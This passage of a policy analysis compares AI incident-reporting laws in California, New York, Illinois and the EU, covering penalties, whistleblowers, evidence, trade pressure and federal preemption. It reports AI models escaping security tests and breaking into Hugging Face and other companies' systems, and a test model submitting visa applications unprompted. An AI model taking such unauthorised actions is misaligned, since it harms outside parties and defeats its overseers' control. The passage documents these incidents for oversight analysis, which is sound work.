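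In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked for a broader exception that would treat any company complying with federal or international frameworks as compliant with California's rules. The legislature allowed only federal substitutes, and only after Cal OES approves them. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) regard the mechanism as a way to avoid duplicate paperwork if Congress or a federal agency creates its own rules. The federal government has since tried to displace state AI laws altogether.

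### What the legislature cut in 2025

SB 53 was considerably stronger in July 2025 than when it passed in September. The July version required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not it led to harm. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property, and deception was reportable without proof that it had increased catastrophic risk. A developer would also have had to report the first time one of its models crossed a danger threshold the company had set. From 2030, an independent auditor with access to all the necessary materials would have checked each year whether the company was following its own safety protocol, and would have sent the attorney general a summary.

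Legislators amended the bill as it left the Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward, and again on September 5. The privacy committee's staff listed the cuts in a September analysis and wrote that they were made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, and removed the audits and the whistleblower protections for contractors. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic AI risk. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

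That last cut affected fewer cases than it seems to. The July draft reserved the $10 million maximum for a company that knowingly created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe and had done so before. A first such offense carried up to $1 million, as it does now. Knowing violations that created no such danger carried up to $100,000, and unknowing ones up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first mistake without a fine. The final law is therefore harsher on paper than the draft for an ordinary late report. The amendments mainly benefited companies that repeatedly and knowingly put people at risk, where a large penalty matters most.

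Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical help with the bill and publicly supported it, writing that without it, competition could tempt developers to scale back their safety programs. TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies, also held discussions with Wiener, but joined the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in opposing the bill unless he changed it further. The three groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which they did not get. The Software & Information Industry Association called the reporting requirements vague, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). OpenAI and Meta saw some merit in the bill but did not endorse it, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to the burden on companies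 and to state regulation in general, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

The public record does not show who asked for which cut. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many details, and his staff replied to a written question, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Legislative officials released letters sent to committees but no direct communications with his office. His communications director said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. Newsom's earlier veto probably also influenced the changes, since Wiener needed a bill the governor would sign. In committee, Wiener described the resulting bill as "very light touch".

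Of the changes, the narrower definition of a protected whistleblower has the clearest explanation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press in December 2025 that AI companies feared insiders would leak trade secrets and attack them publicly. He said that if the law protected too many people, more would use the protection unfairly. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrower definition "concerning".

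The July draft protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members. The enacted law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

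SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. It also protects one who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a missed incident report. The law is therefore somewhat more generous than the San Francisco Public Press suggested when it concluded that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. Employees outside the safety teams keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. An engineer who disclosed that the company had hidden a reportable incident would have some protection whether or not they worked on a safety team. The July draft specifically protected outside testers working under contract, but the final law does not, although contractors who probe models for weaknesses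 may be among the first to see an incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53. It required companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or reasonably believing it had happened. An incident counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a stolen model could be reportable before anyone used it to hurt people. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. State officials could also read the parts of safety plans that companies had redacted, except material protected by federal law.

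The bill then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged her to veto it. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied her to bring it into line with California's SB 53. Hochul's draft amendment replaced the whole bill with language close to SB 53's, according to a City & State New York report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. The sponsors resisted and kept some of their stricter terms.

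Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, an article by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general brings the cases. The act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

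The amended act also creates an office within the New York Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The department has long experience supervising powerful companies, unlike Cal OES, an emergency management agency, and its 2012 settlement with Standard Chartered hurried federal agencies in the HSBC case. But the department could threaten to revoke Standard Chartered's license to operate in New York, a threat it can't make against AI developers because they need no such license.

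Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *State AI Safety Laws*, a briefing by the accounting firm KPMG, which sells audits, the act borrows from both of the other laws and is the first to require independent audits. Large developers must undergo one every year. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 in the last weeks before the bill passed. The July draft of that bill would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the young AI auditing market time to grow.

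A yearly audit could make it riskier for a company not to report an incident, because an outsider would examine its records even if nobody had complained, as HSBC's monitor did. But financial auditors were the first to expose only a tenth of the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied. An AI company that pays its auditor and decides which logs to keep could limit what the auditor finds.

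### What the fines mean to a large developer

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion, or $1 million in less than 18 minutes. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so Google's AI work is counted with the revenue of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet took in about $403 billion in 2025, or $1 million every 78 seconds.

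The table shows how long each company would need to earn the maximum fine for one violation.

| Law | Deadline | Maximum fine | At $20 billion a year | At Alphabet's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million | 26 minutes | 78 seconds |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million for a repeat | 4.4 hours, then 13 hours | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
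| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | 78 seconds, then 4 minutes |

As a share of revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for an AI company with $20 billion in annual revenue is less than a quarter of GM's 2014 fine for late reporting. Congress later tripled the cap on that type of fine. Federal prosecutors took 0.6% of GM's revenue, which would be $120 million for the same AI company. The maximum in New York's original bill was closer to that amount but still well below it. SB 1047's penalties could have reached roughly that level, since they could be as high as 10% of a model's computing cost, or $100 million for a $1 billion model, but only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent danger.

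Tsalidis argued that even a low fine sends a message to technology companies, and that without one they would have no reason to comply. A small penalty at least makes the duty a legal one, which a company's lawyers and directors would be reluctant to ignore openly. But it does little to make a company report a serious incident when reporting would cost it tens of millions of dollars. The San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million by 50 deaths and got $20,000 a life. That comparison is slightly off, because SB 53 fines a company for breaking its duties to report, publish and follow its own rules, not for the deaths themselves, and families could still sue under other laws.

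### Evidence that nobody has to keep

A developer can comply with SB 53's reporting rule and still leave investigators with very little evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53's only record-keeping rule is that a company that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the full version for five years. The rule does not cover logs of what a model did, engineers' messages about it, or a copy of the model as it was at the time of the incident.

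This makes the deception clause especially hard to enforce, because logs would be the best proof of what the model did and when the company knew. If the company routinely deletes its logs every 30 days, they may be gone before anyone asks for them. General laws against destroying evidence apply mainly when an investigation or lawsuit is under way or expected. Cal OES must review each report a developer files, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate the incident or inspect anything.

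Supporters of SB 53 answer that the law's main purpose is to generate information. Woodside, of the Secure AI Project, called it "evidence-generating policy", since nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on how to put the law into practice, argues that lawmakers may entrench the wrong rules if they regulate early and may leave the public exposed if they wait, and that disclosure gives them something to work from in the meantime. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, also defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. One of the Carnegie contributors has since moved to Cal OES, and another, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, has moved to Anthropic.

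The argument is a good reason to begin with disclosure instead of detailed safety standards, but a weaker defense of a law that does not require companies to preserve the evidence, or to report a stolen model until someone is hurt. Singer and Phillips-Robins acknowledged in 2025 that the high bar for reporting might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms, and the 2026 Carnegie report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the first annual summary from Cal OES, due in 2027, contains few or no incidents, legislators will not be able to tell from it whether serious incidents were rare, fell outside the definition, or went unreported.

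## Europe's reporting duty and American companies, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ties the maximum fine for a missed incident report to the company's worldwide revenue, which no American state has done. In July 2025 the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the reporting duty through its AI Office, and most of the companies the office oversees are American.

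### Models and systems

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add others based on factors such as capabilities or number of users. The rules cover every company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act's text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. "Without undue delay" sets no fixed number of days, whereas European companies have 72 hours to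 report a data breach.

Article 73 sets a separate duty for the makers of high-risk AI systems, which are finished products, such as software that screens job applicants, and are often built on somebody else's model. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the maker reports to the national market surveillance authority. The compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* says the maker must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 if somebody has died and two in the gravest cases. If a screening tool built on an OpenAI model caused a serious incident, the toolmaker would have to report it under Article 73, and OpenAI might also have to report it under Article 55.

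Both articles use one definition of a serious incident. As DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, an incident or malfunction counts if an AI system's part in it brings about, even indirectly, one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

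This is much broader than the California list in some respects. One death is enough, even if caused indirectly, whereas SB 53 counts a death only in a few listed situations. It is narrower in other respects, since it does not mention a model that deceives its developer, and a stolen model or a computer break-in would count only if it led to one of the four results. Industry has complained that many of the terms are vague. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on them for Article 73, but the draft expressly excludes the duty of model providers.

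### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail on reporting for model providers is in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign. The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

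| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on AI policy, notes for critical infrastructure. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role in it, the people affected and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports and research, give users a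 way to report them, and keep their records for at least five years.

The Code therefore fixes two of the weaknesses in SB 53. A signatory whose weights are stolen must tell the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, and must preserve evidence about the incident. Both improvements depend on the Code, which companies are free not to sign.

Only the Act is legally binding, and a provider that does not sign the Code can show in another way that it complies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that reports a break-in on day nine has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission could fine it only by establishing that it broke Article 55, and a court might find that the break-in was not a "serious incident". The Act still requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets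 a fine. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Powers, money and staff

The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish model providers until August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days of sales, while SB 53's maximum fine equals 26 minutes of sales.

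The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, said that refusing a request for information, or answering it misleadingly, "is finable on its own". The Commission can therefore punish a company for lying about a concealed incident without first settling whether the incident was serious enough to report. It also imposes fines by its own decision, which a company then has to challenge in the EU's courts, whereas California's attorney general has to win in court before a company is fined.

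Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is far more than the one or two lawyers California expected to need, but the AI safety unit is still small compared with the companies it supervises, and it has to monitor all of them. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, which also runs a confidential channel where people who work with AI providers can report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

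### The first reports and the first requests

The duty had its first serious use in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had entered the systems of three companies during tests. Commission officials said on July 31 that both developers had told the Commission before they told the public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They did so when the Commission could not yet fine them, but silence would have been risky anyway because each incident had outside victims who might have discovered it.

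Commentators disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a formal filing that the Act may not have required. In the legal journal Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act does not apply to research and testing of a model before it goes on the market, so a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test could claim this exemption. However, the Act's preamble calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (*Recital 115*, ai-act-law.eu). Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot override the articles. To be reportable, the break-in also has to fit one of the four harms, and only the Code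 lists cybersecurity breaches by name.

OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, called "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI made the first judgment about whether to report, as it would in California, and the Commission's public response was to stay in contact with the company.

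Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that formal action began on August 24, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information to model providers. It adds that providers whose models pose systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked for more because it considered the documents the companies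 had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also notes. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or formal finding against either company.

### How the Commission has treated American companies

The Commission has never fined an AI developer under the AI Act, so the best evidence of its willingness to do so comes from two other laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest online platforms from abusing their position and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and transparency on platforms and allows fines of up to 6%.

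In April 2025 the Commission issued its first DMA fines, to Apple for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and to Meta for making users either accept tracking for advertisements or pay for a subscription. In December 2025 it issued the first DSA fine, to Musk's social network X, because X's paid check marks misled users about who had been verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it kept researchers from public data. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google for favoring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers much as Apple had (European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026)).

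| Company | Time from opening the case to the fine | Fine | Share of yearly revenue | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 13 months | €500 million | 0.15% | 10% |
| Meta | 13 months | €200 million | 0.14% | 10% |
| X | 24 months | €120 million | About 5% | 6% |
| Google | 28 months | €890 million | 0.25% | 10% |

X does not publish its revenue, so its figure is based on outside estimates of $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year. The other three companies paid 1% to 3% of the legal maximum. Critics called Google's fine negligible compared with its revenue, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Union imposes a monster fine of €890m on Google* (2026).

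The fines may have been small simply because the breaches were short. The DMA's obligations had applied only since March 2024, and the Commission sets fines by how serious a breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company had done it before. In March 2024 it had fined Apple €1.8 billion under older competition law for similar restrictions on music apps, which had lasted almost ten years. But a month before the 2025 fines, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission wanted to keep them modest, partly to avoid retaliation from President Trump. Either or both explanations could be true, and the published decisions don't give enough information to tell.

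If the Commission used the AI Act as it used the DMA against Google, it would impose about 2.5% of the maximum fine, or $15 million for the developer with $20 billion in revenue. The company in the earlier example gains $3 million by hiding an incident. If it had a 17% chance of punishment, the full $600 million fine would give an expected penalty of $102 million, far more than enough to deter it. A $15 million fine would give an expected penalty of $2.6 million, so the company would still gain slightly by hiding the incident.

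In an older case, from 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information when seeking approval to buy WhatsApp. The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's revenue, and the law allowed up to 1% for each infringement. That was a far larger share of the maximum than the Commission later imposed on Apple, Meta or Google, perhaps because misleading a regulator is easier to prove and harder to excuse than unlawful app store terms.

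In addition to the fines, the DMA decision ordered Google to change its conduct within 60 days or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Act has no such recurring penalty for model providers, though the Commission can fine a company that ignores an order to restrict a model.

Apple, Meta and X all challenged their fines in the EU's General Court, which had not ruled on any of them by early 2026. These cases take years. In 2018 Google challenged a €4.34 billion fine over its Android software, and the court reduced it to €4.125 billion in 2022. In 2024 the court annulled a €1.49 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Google in 2019.

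### Pressure from Washington

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against governments whose fines or taxes on American technology companies he considers unfair. In an August trade deal, the United States and the EU committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted its digital laws were not up for negotiation.

The following month, the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade, objected because the EU was waiting for Washington to cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission held the decision back, then fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. Šefčovič's objection resembles George Osborne's letter about HSBC in 2012, when an official responsible for the economy also warned against a penalty for reasons unrelated to the offense, but this time the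 warning delayed the penalty only briefly.

After the fine on X in December 2025, US pressure extended to particular European companies and people. The US trade representative's office named European firms that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market, and warned that US law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, they included the software company SAP and the French developer Mistral AI, which is subject to the AI Act. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would defend its right to make its own rules.

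But it was willing to discuss one of those rules, the DMA. In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides were discussing it "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank that favors retaliation.

The EU fined Google on July 23 despite the talks. In announcing the fine, Virkkunen said the Commission would "not hesitate" to use its tools. Greer's office said the decision created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). The next day Trump announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate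 EU trade practices*). The investigation was based on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign policies that it finds burden American commerce. In August the EU rejected further American complaints, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026), and ten days later the AI Office sent its first requests to model providers.

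### Freedom and exposure

The Commission has less reason for some of the fears that protected HSBC and Boeing, because most of the workers, shareholders and lenders who would suffer if an American AI developer collapsed live outside the EU. The Commission also doesn't need campaign donations from the industry, and no European government relies on these companies for its military plans as much as Washington relies on Boeing. Garrett's figures on foreign companies' guilty pleas in the United States fit this pattern.

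Foreign governments can retaliate, however, and the cost falls on people with no connection to the case. In an interview with Feng (2026) for *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, trade consultant Yan Guangpu observed that Section 301 tends to extend a dispute into trade, so European exporters outside technology may pay for a fine on an American platform. Carmakers and winemakers can then lobby the Commission to be lenient. The Commission is unusually open to such lobbying because it both negotiates the EU's trade deals and enforces its digital laws, and its members decide on large fines together. California's attorney general does not face tariffs, although the federal government can put pressure on a state in other ways.

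Evidence is also harder to get from abroad, because the logs and most of the engineers are in the United States. Those engineers can use the AI Office's whistleblower channel, but one in San Francisco who lost their job for doing so would have to rely mainly on American law. The EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Complying with such requests became mandatory in August, but a company can still answer slowly or delay selling a model in Europe, which would leave Europeans without tools that their competitors and attackers have.

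The Commission has kept issuing fines under pressure, but most have been tiny fractions of what the law allows. Keeping them small may not have helped much, since X's fine was the smallest of the four and the visa bans followed within three weeks. Musk's ties to Trump and the dispute over free speech probably explain some of the anger over X's fine. A fine for a late incident report would raise neither issue unless the company was Musk's.

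## Federal and state governments contest who may enforce, 2025 to 2026

The American government, which threatened tariffs over Europe's fines, has also tried to stop its own states from regulating AI. The outcome matters because federal and state officials have different reasons to go easy on a large company. A president who wants American AI companies to succeed can appoint federal officials who agree and dismiss those who do not. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter, who had wanted to take Facebook to court in 2019. A president can also cancel a punishment. That same month Trump pardoned the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The company had pleaded guilty under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that HSBC and TD Bank broke, and a judge had fined it $100 million in January.

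State attorneys general do not work for the president, and the president cannot pardon offenses under state law. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois. If one prosecutor declines to bring a case, another still can. PG&E, for example, faced both federal and county prosecutors.

Incident reports have less of this protection. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the enacting state's attorney general can sue over a missing report. Every state also has a general law against deceiving consumers, which its attorney general can use against a developer that misrepresents how safe its products are. But under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a whole subject.

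### Attempts to displace the state laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The ban would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because senators had nearly agreed on a five-year ban until the deal collapsed on June 30.

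Congressional leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the proposal, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress left the proposal out of the final bill.

On December 11, 2025, Trump turned to an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The department created the task force in January 2026. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

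Two parts of the order bear directly on incident reporting. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might violate the Constitution by compelling developers to disclose or report information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, had to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. In September 2025, the FCC had already asked for comments on whether state AI laws were obstructing telephone service. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and 23 others replied that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI, so it cannot override state laws about them.

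The task force would have a difficult case against SB 53's reporting rule. It could argue that the rule burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. It could also argue that the rule forces companies to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. An SB 53 incident report is mostly factual, so the reporting rule looks much safer from this challenge than SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. The task force also cannot argue that the rule conflicts with a federal law on AI incidents, because Congress has not passed one.

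In August 2026 the Justice Department supported a challenge to a state law on a different subject, Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest backing xAI, Musk's AI company, which was suing the state over the ban. A statement of interest gives a court the government's opinion without making the government a party to the case. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

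Federal pressure may also work outside the courts. A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the December order had also criticized. Colorado had repealed the law by then, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The order was probably not the only cause, because Colorado's legislators had postponed the law in August 2025, four months before the order.

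A federal statute would threaten the state duties more than any lawsuit. The White House proposed a national framework in 2026 that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a narrower draft by one Republican and one Democrat. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

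That three-year bar would almost certainly cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but probably not general consumer protection laws, because they apply to every business. Attorneys general could still sue a developer for misleading its customers, but could no longer fine it for hiding an incident from the state.

Another bipartisan bill would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A shutdown order would resemble California's suspension of Cruise.

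The states object to losing their laws and getting nothing in return, but not to federal rules as such. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Five days later, US Attorney General Todd Blanche said that new AI laws were unnecessary, citing existing regulations and favoring cautious enforcement (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats, who won control in the November elections, will decide what replaces it.

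### The White House Accord

On the day Blanche spoke, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The industry also helped write the terms. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the preliminary version before the meeting with Trump, according to Semafor reporting cited in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball).

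The September text had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. By the same date each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the dated commitments is a promise to report incidents.

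Auditors get much of their important information from a company's own staff, who may be wary of talking. Duball notes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

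No government can sue a company simply for breaking the Accord. Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it "does not create legally binding rules", though Trump has called it "morally binding". The promises could still be enforced indirectly, because a company that publicly promises an audit and does not carry one out may be deceiving its customers. The FTC could bring such a case, though probably without a fine, as with Uber. State attorneys general could sue under their own consumer laws. California's allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts decide how many violations a single deception involves.

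A company's Accord commitments would also become enforceable in California if the company wrote them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. Company lawyers can avoid this by keeping the commitments out of the framework or wording them as aims.

### A federal demand for incident reports

Ten days after the Accord, the administration did ask for incident reports. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded on October 9 with a statement to every AI company. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional".

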